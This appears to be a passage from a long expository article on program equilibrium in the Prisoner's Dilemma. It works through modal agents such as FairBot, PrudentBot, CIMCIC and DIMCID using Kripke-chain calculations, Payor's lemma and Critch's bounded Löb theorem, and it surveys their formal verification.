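FairBot ends up with 3 and CUPOD with −1. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so each takes its default action.

The shortcut of replacing p with ⊤ works for an equation p ↔ □χ(p) because □χ(p) and □χ(⊤) have the same truth value at every world. As long as χ(p) has been true at all lower worlds, p is true, so writing ⊤ instead makes no difference. Above the first world at which χ(p) fails, both □χ(p) and □χ(⊤) are false.

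*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* also works down the chain from the top. Suppose that two players follow the revised definition of fairness, A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A), and that the first defects at some world. Then there is a lower world where □A is true and the second player defects. That defection requires a still lower world where □B is true and the first player defects. But □A was true one step above, so the first player cooperates at that lower world, a contradiction. This argument goes two worlds deep. The post compares it with an earlier attempt at FairBot's original rule, which used the auxiliary sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem and went four worlds deep. It suggests that the shorter argument is closer to how people reason, with one player imagining the other, who imagines the first. The calculation from the bottom up is short for both rules.

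### How many FairBots there are

Several differently worded rules are equivalent to □B. Another forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself. According to a comment on the post, it is, provided the formula has no nested boxes. The comment has had no formal review, but its claim is easy to check.

The action of such an agent can depend only on □p, □¬p and □⊥. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false. The agent can safely cooperate only when □p is true, because otherwise the opponent might defect. This leaves just two choices: whether to cooperate when □p is true, and what to do in the imaginary case of world 0. They give four formulas: ⊥, □⊥, □p ∧ ¬□⊥ and □p. The first two never lead to cooperation in reality. The third looks like a more careful FairBot, since it cooperates only if PA is consistent *and* proves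 that the opponent cooperates. Two copies of it both defect:

| World | □p | □⊥ | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | Defects |
| 1 | false | false | Defects |
| 2 | false | false | Defects |

The extra condition makes both copies defect at world 0. Cooperation is then not provable at world 1, so they defect there and at every higher world. FairBot therefore cooperates with its copy only because it would cooperate at world 0, a case that never occurs.

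Nested boxes give other solutions, such as the comment's formula □□p, which describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves the opponent's cooperation. This program cooperates with itself and is unexploitable if PA is sound. But against DefectBot it cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects only from world 2 onward, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this for FairBot. PrudentBot requires such a proof before it cooperates, so it cooperates with FairBot but not with the □□p program.

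### Why only behaviour matters

The calculation uses only the formulas from the programs' texts. Barasz and colleagues state this as a theorem. They call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they take the same action against every opponent. A program is behavioural if it provably takes the same action against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents. The theorem is that all modal agents are behavioural. If Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, then the statements about Y in a modal agent's formula are provably equivalent to those about Z, and in GL, replacing a statement with a provably equivalent one does not change the result.

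CliqueBot is not behavioural, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with a comment added at the end, even though the two copies take the same action against every opponent. Therefore, no modal formula describes it.

Behavioural equivalence depends on what PA can prove, so two programs that always act alike may not be equivalent. DefectBot always defects, and so does a program that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, but PA can prove this only for DefectBot. CUPOD therefore finds a proof that DefectBot defects, and it defects in return. It finds no such proof for the other program, so it cooperates and earns −1.

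Equivalent programs can also get different outcomes when the opponent is not behavioural. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same test, so the two programs take the same action against every opponent. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to FairBot's. JustBot finds a proof that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates, but the opponent defects because JustBot's text is different. No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because a modal agent takes the same action against JustBot as against FairBot, and FairBot cannot be exploited.

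### What computers have checked

Barasz and colleagues report that two of them wrote a program that used this kind of calculation to check the paper's results. Such a program can work out the result of any particular match, but it cannot check every modal agent, so general theorems such as the one about behaviour still need proofs.

Proof assistants can check such proofs line by line. Logicians have used one of them, HOL Light, to verify that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true in all its standard Kripke models, and to search automatically for a proof of a formula or a counterexample. A. M. Berns's Lean library, *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026), covers the modal agents themselves, without length limits. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest work to their own, although the library has no evaluator for running the programs.

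Two other Lean projects deal with programs whose proof searches are limited. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalizes nine programs and includes hand-written proofs of how they play against one another. Duclaux and colleagues' formalization runs to about 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months, but this does not make it less reliable, because Lean accepts a theorem only after checking its proof. One of its theorems shows that in the length-limited match between FairBot and CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates whenever both programs have the same limit. Lean cannot check whether the definitions express what the authors intended, so readers have to judge that themselves. Duclaux and colleagues keep this task manageable by adding only ten basic definitions to an existing library of mathematical logic.

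## Choosing the condition the program tries to prove

FairBot is the matching rule with a box in front of its condition. The nested rule can take a box in the same place:

A ↔ □(A ↔ B).

A program with this boxed nested rule cooperates if and only if PA proves that the two programs take the same action. Slepnev's program searched for a proof of this kind. There are two close relatives. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* introduces CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". Without a length limit, its rule is

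A ↔ □(A → B),

which is the rule that van der Hoek and colleagues tried, with a box added. The revised definition of fairness based on James Payor's suggestion, which we can call Payor's rule, is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

Its "if" part is that PA *proves* the player's cooperation, not merely that the player cooperates.

### What the box changes

The plain nested rule had no solution against DefectBot and two against CooperateBot. The boxed version has exactly one in each case.

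Against DefectBot, B is false, so "A ↔ B" is equivalent to ¬A and the rule becomes A ↔ □¬A. The solution is □⊥, so the program defects. The plain rule gave a contradiction in this case, but under this rule it is true that the program defects, and PA cannot prove it. If PA could, the program would respond to the proof by cooperating, and PA would then prove both that the program defects and that it cooperates.

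Against CooperateBot, B is true, so "A ↔ B" is equivalent to A and the rule becomes A ↔ □A. By Löb's theorem, the program cooperates.

Two copies of the boxed nested rule, possibly in different programming languages, follow A ↔ □(A ↔ B) and B ↔ □(B ↔ A). The two right-hand sides are equivalent, so PA proves A ↔ B directly from the program texts. Both programs search for a proof of A ↔ B, so both find one and cooperate. The argument does not use Löb's theorem.

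The table adds the other rules.

| Rule | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, A ↔ □B | A ↔ □⊤: cooperates | A ↔ □⊥: defects | Cooperates, by Löb's theorem |
| Boxed nested rule, A ↔ □(A ↔ B) | A ↔ □A: cooperates, by Löb's theorem | A ↔ □¬A: defects | Cooperates, because A ↔ B has an immediate proof |
| CIMCIC, A ↔ □(A → B) | A ↔ □⊤: cooperates | A ↔ □¬A: defects | Cooperates, by the short proof below |
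| Payor's rule, A ↔ □(□A → B) | A ↔ □⊤: cooperates | A ↔ □¬□A: defects | Cooperates, by Payor's lemma (below) |

The outcomes agree because all four rules describe the same behaviour. If you replace any A inside the box with ⊤, each rule reduces to □B. *Is there only one FairBot?* points this out for Slepnev's and Payor's definitions. A July 2026 follow-up to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

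So the boxed nested rule is unexploitable and cooperates with its own kind, but its inner condition was supposed to exclude CooperateBot and doesn't. In PA, that condition is a statement about outputs, and two programs that both cooperate take the same action even if one would have cooperated anyway.

The equivalence holds when the proof searches have no length limit. With a limit, the length of each proof matters. Duclaux and colleagues could only reduce the length-limited match between CIMCIC and CUPOD to questions about how short a theory's proof of its own consistency up to a given length can be.

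### Which matches need Löb's theorem

The rules differ in what it takes to prove their outcomes, and deleting the boxes shows part of the difference. The three derivability conditions remain correct if we read □φ as φ. So if these conditions and ordinary logic were enough to prove that two programs cooperate, the same proof with every box deleted would show that their rules, also without boxes, force cooperation.

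For two FairBots, the plain rules are A ↔ B and B ↔ A. Mutual defection satisfies both, so these rules alone can't prove cooperation, and the argument also needs Löb's theorem or the self-referential sentence behind it. The same is true of the boxed nested rule against CooperateBot, because deleting the box leaves A ↔ A, which defection also satisfies. But when two followers of the plain nested rule meet, mutual cooperation is the only solution, so the proof that their boxed versions cooperate doesn't need Löb's theorem.

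CIMCIC avoids the theorem in both cases. One can imagine two CIMCICs in a standoff, each ready to cooperate if that would imply the other's cooperation, with nothing in either program to break the cycle. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* uses a length-limited version of Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate. Without length limits, four steps are enough:

1. □A → B. If PA proves A, it also proves B → A, and the second program cooperates when it finds a proof of B → A.
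2. A → □A. The first program cooperates only if PA proves A → B. By internal necessitation, PA then proves that this proof exists, and so proves that the first program cooperates.
3. A → B, from steps 2 and 1.
4. A. PA has just proved A → B, so the first program finds the proof and cooperates. By step 3, the second does too.

If the two texts are identical, A → B is just A → A, which needs no argument at all.

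### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023), Andrew Critch presents the general result behind Payor's rule, a lemma due to Payor:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution, line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
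| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Necessitation, line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3 |

When a program with Payor's rule plays against an exact copy of itself, A and B are the same sentence, and the rule becomes A ↔ □(□A → A). The right-to-left direction is the lemma's assumption with A as x, so PA proves A.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, the lemma's proof doesn't need the auxiliary sentence ψ, the diagonal lemma used to construct it, or internal necessitation. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. A comment on his post gives the intuition that the program works out its opponent's reasoning, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes, so the regress stops after one step.

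Löb's theorem can prove anything that Payor's lemma can, because line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem. In the other direction, FairBot's text gives □A → A, and deriving Payor's assumption from that requires Löb's axiom. *Comparing Payor & Löb* suggests reading □x as belief in x and □(□x → x) as trust in x, meaning a proof that belief in x would be correct. In these terms, Löb's theorem is about sentences that are true if PA believes them, and Payor's lemma is about sentences that are true if PA trusts them. The lemma's proof is short because a program with Payor's rule acts on trust directly.

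The shorter proof may also carry over to uncertain beliefs. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) interprets □x as the statement that the probability of x exceeds a fixed threshold. Distribution then fails in general. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, x and x → y can each have probability 0.91 while y has probability 0.82. But if x → y is certain, y is at least as probable as x. Payor's proof uses distribution only in line 2, where the implication is a tautology, so the proof still works. The proof of Löb's theorem applies distribution to □ψ → φ, which PA has not proved at that point.

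Critch's own application is to groups. Let E mean that all three members of a group cooperate, and let each member cooperate if it can prove □E → E, that is, if a proof that everyone cooperates would be enough for everyone to cooperate. If PA proves □E → E, all three members find the proof, so □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, everyone cooperates. (Critch also allows the members to use different theories, provided each extends PA.)

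One reader objected that a member could also end up cooperating by proving that there is no proof of E. □E → E would then be trivially true because its "if" part is false, and the member would cooperate with a group that might contain a defector. This is not a problem when all the members search in PA, because by Löb's theorem PA proves □E → E only if it proves E. We need the theorem to show that the rule is safe, even though we can prove that the group cooperates without it.

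### A small change that ruins the rule

In DIMCID, the false "if" part does cause trouble. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* proposes DIMCID as a way to pre-empt exploitation: defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent, and otherwise cooperate. Its rule is

¬A ↔ □(A → ¬B).

The paper sets DIMCID's match against CooperateBot as an "easy" exercise and gives mutual cooperation as the answer. This seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects, so "if I cooperate, it defects" looks unprovable.

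Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong and that DIMCID defects against every program. Write p for "DIMCID defects" and q for "the opponent defects". The sentence "if not p, then q" is equivalent to "p or q", so the rule becomes

p ↔ □(p ∨ q).

If PA proves p, it also proves p ∨ q, and DIMCID then defects. So □p → p, and by Löb's theorem PA proves p. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's action q. The published proof is for the program with a limit on proof length, which defects against any given opponent once that limit is large enough.

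Despite their apparent symmetry, CIMCIC and DIMCID affect their conditions in opposite ways when they act on a proof. CIMCIC cooperates when it proves A → B, which makes A true, so the opponent must cooperate for the implication to hold. DIMCID defects when it proves A → ¬B, which makes A false, so the implication holds whatever the opponent does. Exchanging cooperation and defection throughout CIMCIC instead gives ¬A ↔ □(¬A → ¬B), "defect if my defection implies yours". This reduces to CUPOD, which, unlike DIMCID, cooperates with CooperateBot.

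The correction also settles what happens when DIMCID plays the length-limited FairBot, which the 2022 paper left open. DIMCID defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects too. The correction does not affect the paper's theorems that two copies of DIMCID defect against each other and that DIMCID and CUPOD do too.

### PrudentBot

To exclude CooperateBot, a program needs evidence that its opponent does not cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, gets this evidence from a third program. It cooperates if and only if

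- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

Write Q for "the opponent defects against DefectBot". PA+1 proves Q exactly when PA proves that Q follows from PA's consistency, so the rule is

A ↔ □B ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Q).

On the chain of worlds, ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true everywhere else. The second box is therefore true at a world exactly when Q is true at every lower world except world 0. CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot, so Q is false at every world and the second box is false from world 2 upwards.

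| World | □B | □(¬□⊥ → Q) | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | true | true | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | true | false | Defects | Cooperates |
| 3 | true | false | Defects | Cooperates |

PrudentBot defects and earns 3. Against DefectBot, □B is false at world 1 and every higher world, so PrudentBot defects in all of them, as FairBot does.

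The exception at world 0 determines whether PrudentBot can cooperate with its own copy. When two PrudentBots meet, Q is the statement that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which is false at world 0 and true from world 1 on. The next table compares PrudentBot with a variant that looks for both proofs in PA. The variant's rule is A ↔ □B ∧ □Q, and it treats DefectBot as PrudentBot does at every world.

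| World | Q | □Q | □(¬□⊥ → Q) | Two variants using PA | Two PrudentBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 1 | true | false | true | Defect | Cooperate |
| 2 | true | false | true | Defect | Cooperate |

The variant defects against its own copy because PA cannot rule out the imaginary case in which PA proves everything, and in that case the copy would cooperate even with DefectBot. PA+1 rules out this case, so PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy. Q has the same values for FairBot, so PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot, while the variant defects against it.

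The variant defects against every modal agent. PA can prove both sentences only if the agent cooperates with the variant and defects against DefectBot at world 0. This is impossible because every boxed statement is true at world 0, so a modal agent takes the same action there against all opponents.

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, and its first check alone ensures this. The check on DefectBot can therefore be as lenient as we like without risking the lone cooperator's payoff. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a theory much stronger than PA+1 for this check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. For example, PrudentBot rejects the □□p program from the previous section, but a version that used PA+2 for the second check would cooperate with it and earn 2.

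*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* asked whether a length-limited PrudentBot exists, and Duclaux and colleagues have since constructed one.

### Doing without a third program

DefectBot seems an arbitrary test. PrudentBot's choice should depend on how the opponent would respond if *PrudentBot* defected, and the opponent's move against DefectBot is only indirect evidence of this. An opponent that defects against DefectBot and cooperates with every other program passes the test, although it would have cooperated with PrudentBot even if PrudentBot had defected.

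In a comment, the author of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* tried to ask the question directly. The proposed program cooperates if it can prove both that its provable cooperation would lead to the opponent's cooperation and that its provable defection would lead to the opponent's defection:

A ↔ □((□A → B) ∧ (□¬A → ¬B)).

This condition is close to the nested rule read as a policy, which cooperates only with opponents that match, but a program that uses it defects against everyone. At world 0, □A and □¬A are both true, so the condition requires the opponent to both cooperate and defect there. The condition therefore fails at world 0, which makes the boxed statement false at every higher world. The author found this problem in the match against FairBot and thought it looked fatal.

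Adding a consistency assumption, as PrudentBot does, cannot repair the rule. The previous section's theorem about rank-0 agents shows that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. The theorem covers rules that mention their own output, since each is equivalent to a rule that does not. It also covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the other agent cooperates with it. So any modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot must check the behavior of a third program.

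A rank-0 agent can still exploit CooperateBot if it gives up cooperating with FairBot. Take a program that cooperates if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates and PA does not:

A ↔ ¬□B ∧ □(¬□⊥ → B).

PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so this program defects against it. Two copies cooperate:

| World | □B | □(¬□⊥ → B) | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | Defects |
| 1 | false | true | Cooperates |
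| 2 | false | true | Cooperates |

The program is unexploitable if PA+1 is sound, so it passes the three tests set at the start, and it also exploits CooperateBot. But it defects at world 0, so PA cannot prove that it cooperates, and it and FairBot defect against each other. The program recognizes opponents that are cautious in the same way it is, which FairBot is not.

### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

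PrudentBot's extra check is worthwhile only if it is right to defect against CooperateBot. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 with the standard payoffs, and Binmore required a rational player to take such opportunities. But many people feel that it is better to cooperate, as FairBot does. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes this as playing fair rather than playing to win, and says it justifies FairBot's name.

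Barasz and colleagues reply that this feeling comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person. They describe someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. Staying at home is better for this person and for everyone they might infect. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak, but it is very unlikely to. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by going out and infecting friends. Agents in the world are not labelled, and under a broad enough description almost anything that seems to pursue a goal could count as a CooperateBot in some dilemma.

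They admit that the example is facetious, but they also say what would change their minds. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, it would no longer be a CooperateBot, and negotiating with it might make sense. If the host cared about the virus as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second point answers much of the moral objection. Someone who thinks it wrong to take advantage of a trusting partner values the partner's payoff, so defecting is not really worth 3 to that person.

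PrudentBot also has practical advantages and disadvantages. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* notes that in a population of programs, PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of existence. That would make it harder for DefectBots to survive, because they exploit CooperateBots. However, the paper also notes that PrudentBot needs more computation to run an additional proof search. This check can also reject a good partner. FairBot and the □□p program cooperate and get 2 each, while PrudentBot and the □□p program both defect and get 0.

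Defecting against CooperateBot may also lead other programs to defect against PrudentBot. For example, a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that provably cooperate with CooperateBot would cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot. A reader described such a program in the comments on *Is there only one FairBot?*, mistaking it for JustBot, which actually tests its opponents against FairBot. Whether PrudentBot does better than FairBot overall therefore depends on how many CooperateBots it meets and how many of its other opponents base their moves on how it treats CooperateBot.

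### Why no rule is best against every opponent

An opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program, so for any program X, some opponent defects against X and cooperates with every other program. No X therefore gets the best available result against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues compare this with negative results by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) about players modelled as Turing machines. They then ask whether PrudentBot might at least be the best modal agent, since modal agents respond only to a program's behaviour, not its text.

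An opponent can discriminate between programs by their behaviour alone. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. WaitFairBot, described below, is slow to cooperate. The table gives the payoffs of four programs against these two and some more familiar opponents.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | TrollBot | WaitFairBot |
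|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

PrudentBot earns at least as much as the other three against the first four opponents, but CooperateBot does better against the last two. TrollBot is an example of a general construction. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent W, another modal agent can cooperate with one of them and defect against the other by checking what its opponent provably does against W. A useful standard of optimality therefore has to allow for some losses to opponents of this kind.

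No modal agent can distinguish JustBot from FairBot, so a standard based only on matches between modal agents must give the two programs the same rating, even though only FairBot is safe against all programs.

WaitFairBot shows that any modal agent can give up on a partner too early. For each number K there is a version with the rule

A ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → B),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. The sentence □ᴷ⊥ is true at the worlds below K and false from K upwards. WaitFairBot therefore defects at worlds 0 to K, whatever its opponent does. From world K+1 it cooperates as long as the opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K upwards. With K = 0 it is the "more careful FairBot" that failed to cooperate with its own copy.

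Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, but it is short when written in terms of the chain of worlds. A modal agent's action at world K depends only on what happens at worlds 0 to K−1. At those worlds WaitFairBot behaves exactly like DefectBot, both towards the agent and towards any third program the agent consults. So at world K the agent acts as it would against DefectBot, which means it defects if K is large enough. WaitFairBot then defects at world K+1 and every later world, which rules out mutual cooperation.

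For FairBot and PrudentBot, K = 1 is already large enough. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+(K+1) would cooperate with the WaitFairBot for that K, but it would fail to cooperate with versions that have a larger K, so no theory the programmer chooses is strong enough for every WaitFairBot.

Barasz and colleagues do not give up on optimality. They expect opponents that ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and opponents that respond to them sensibly, like FairBot and PrudentBot, to be far more common than TrollBot or JustBot. PrudentBot does well against all the common ones. They leave open whether any formal definition can capture this idea of a natural opponent.

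## Making it work with a limited proof search

FairBot needs an oracle because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", gives up at a fixed length k. Its template is FairBot's with a change in the third line:

```
t = #; me = fill(t, t);
goal = the sentence "program opponent returns C on input me";
if goal has a proof of at most k symbols then return C else return D
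```

DUPOC's rule is A ↔ □ₖB. The search always ends because there are only finitely many texts of at most k symbols. A limit on the number of lines would not guarantee this, since a line can be any length. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of exactly 1,000 symbols, so nobody can find out what DUPOC does by running it, and we have to prove it instead.

### Why a short proof seems impossible

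Against its own copy, DUPOC(k) follows A ↔ □ₖA. It cooperates only if some proof of at most k symbols shows that it cooperates.

PA can always prove what DUPOC(k) does, because the run is finite and a proof can list every step. But the run includes a search through an enormous number of candidate proofs, so listing it takes many more than k symbols, which is too long for DUPOC(k) to use. A usable proof must establish how the search ends without carrying it out. The obvious shortcut is to reason about what the other copy finds, but that depends on what the first copy finds, and so on.

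Andrew Critch solved the problem in 2016 in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He reports that he had put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them.

For small k, DUPOC(k) does defect, as predicted. A proof has to contain the sentence it proves, so if k is less than the length of the sentence that DUPOC(k) searches for a proof of, it can't find one and defects against everyone.

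### Löb's theorem with lengths

Critch's theorem concerns a formula p(k) with a gap for the number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Where the limit on a proof's length is a longer expression, we write it in brackets, so □[f(k)] means "provable with a proof of at most f(k) symbols". Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough, in a sense explained below. The bounded Löb theorem states:

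If PA ⊢ ∀k (□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)), then there is a number k̂ such that PA ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

In the assumption, "for all k" is inside the theorem that PA proves, so one proof has to cover every k. A separate proof for each k would not be enough, because those proofs might get longer as k grows. The number k̂, however, is chosen outside PA, once p and f are fixed.

k̂ is an ordinary number because it is the point after which certain ordinary functions stay above others, so we can write it into the theorem that PA proves. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, worried that it might not be. PA's axioms also hold in "non-standard" models, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. If k̂ were one of those, the theorem would not apply to any program we could run. The practical worry remains that k̂ may be far too large to use.

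The proof follows that of Löb's theorem while keeping count of symbols. It assumes that PA writes numbers in binary, so that k takes about log k symbols (all logarithms here have base 2), and that proofs may define abbreviations. The derivability conditions then take these forms, where c stands for some constant:

| Condition | With lengths |
|---|---|
| Necessitation | If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then PA ⊢ □ₖφ. |
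| Distribution | PA ⊢ □[a](φ → χ) → (□[b]φ → □[a + b + c]χ) |
| Internal necessitation | PA ⊢ □[a]φ → □[E(a)]□[a]φ |
| Filling in a number | If PA ⊢ ∀k φ(k), then PA ⊢ ∀k □[c log k]φ(k), for large k. |

The function E in the third row gives the number of symbols PA needs to check a proof. If φ has a proof of a symbols, PA can prove in E(a) symbols that this proof exists.

The proof has seven steps and uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

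1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which PA proves, for all k, that ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Combined with step 1, it gives a proof of □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k). The extra cost is a multiple of log k.
3. By internal necessitation, □[g(k)]ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) symbols.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k) when k is large.
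5. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is then true. So for large k, PA has proved □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
6. Steps 1 to 5 make up a single proof that covers all large k. Filling in a particular k costs only a multiple of log k, which is less than g(k) when k is large. So ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
7. By steps 5 and 6, p(k) is true for all large k.

Step 6 shows how a short proof is possible. The proof is one general argument that doesn't follow the search for any particular k, and applying it to a given k takes little more than writing k down.

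Steps 4 and 6 also determine how fast f has to grow. There must be room for g between log k and f(k), so f(k) has to outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch estimated that E would be roughly linear in practice, but did not prove this for a particular system. The estimate is based on the fact that a computer checking whether a line follows from earlier ones mainly has to compare strings, which takes time proportional to their length. DUPOC doesn't need E to be linear. Its limit is k itself, so f(k) = k, and any polynomial E is small enough because k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k, though an exponential E could be too large.

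Critch published the theorem in a logic journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). In 2026, Levine was using an AI model to check a list of open problems when it found a gap in the published proof. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions that July. Levine states the remaining problem as proving the "internal domination" that the theorem needs. This suggests that PA itself must be able to prove that f outgrows the other lengths. It is not enough for this to be true, because step 4 uses it inside PA.

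### DUPOC against its own copy

Let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this for all k at once from the template, so

PA ⊢ ∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k)).

The bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k implies that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy for all k greater than some threshold k̂.

The theorem doesn't specify how large k̂ is or what happens just below it. Levine lists finding an explicit value for a particular proof system as an open problem, and proposes starting with a weak system and two simple programs, for which a computer could tabulate the smallest k at which cooperation appears.

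DUPOC is unexploitable at every k, for the same reason FairBot is. Two DUPOCs with k above k̂ therefore form a program equilibrium.

### Different programs with different limits

Two authors are unlikely to choose the same limit. Suppose DUPOC(m) meets DUPOC(n), where n is so large that its binary digits take more than m symbols. DUPOC(m) cannot write down its goal within m symbols, so it defects. A program meant to cooperate with many others needs a larger limit for opponents with longer texts.

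Critch builds this into a general criterion. Let G be an increasing function, and let Aₖ be a program with a parameter k. He calls Aₖ G-fair if PA proves:

If "the opponent cooperates with Aₖ" has a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's text) symbols, then Aₖ cooperates.

This is the "if" half of FairBot's rule, with an allowance added. CooperateBot satisfies it, and so does a DUPOC whose limit includes the allowance. The criterion doesn't specify what language the program is written in, how it searches, or what it does when it finds no proof.

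He then proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs Aₖ and Bₖ have a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all m and n above r. The limits m and n can be very different.

To prove this, he applies the bounded Löb theorem to a statement about all large limits together:

p(k) = "for all m > k and n > k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other".

Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, for a function f that grows more slowly than k but fast enough for the theorem. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate, with length at most 4f(k) plus a small multiple of log m and log n. Each program must find this proof within its limit. The text of Aₘ contains the number m, so it has more than log m symbols, and Bₙ's allowance for it grows with m. Critch shows that G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) is enough. Both programs then find their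 proofs and cooperate, so p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, as the theorem requires.

The allowance need not be large. If E is linear, f(k) = (log k)² grows fast enough, and an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² symbols suffices for an opponent whose text has ℓ symbols.

### A proof system with a known cost

Duclaux and colleagues replace Critch's assumptions about the proof system with theorems about a particular system, S. S is PA with two added constants for the actions, c_C and c_D, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. It writes numbers in binary and does not use abbreviations. A proof's length is its total number of symbols, including those repeated from one step to the next.

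Their main technical result is a bound on E. They show that if a sentence has a proof of length a (in symbols), S can prove that this proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded by a polynomial in a of degree 16. S can also prove this bound. It is much weaker than the linear bound Critch expected, but it is enough for the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k, so DUPOC's cooperation with its own copy no longer depends on an unproved assumption about E.

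With a degree of 16, k̂ may still be very large. Suppose we choose g(k) = (log k)² and ignore all constants. With E(n) = n, the proof requires (log k)² to be less than k, which is true for every k above 16. With E(n) = n¹⁶, it requires (log k)³² to be less than k, which is false from k = 3 until k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. These are not the real thresholds, but they show how strongly the guarantee depends on the work needed to check proofs.

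### DUPOC against CUPOD

CUPOD(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* left open what happens when CUPOD(k) meets DUPOC(k). The calculation on the chain of worlds gives an answer for unlimited searches, but it doesn't account for proof lengths. Löb's theorem doesn't help directly either, because neither program makes its target statement true by finding a proof of it. If DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC cooperates, but this gives CUPOD no reason to cooperate.

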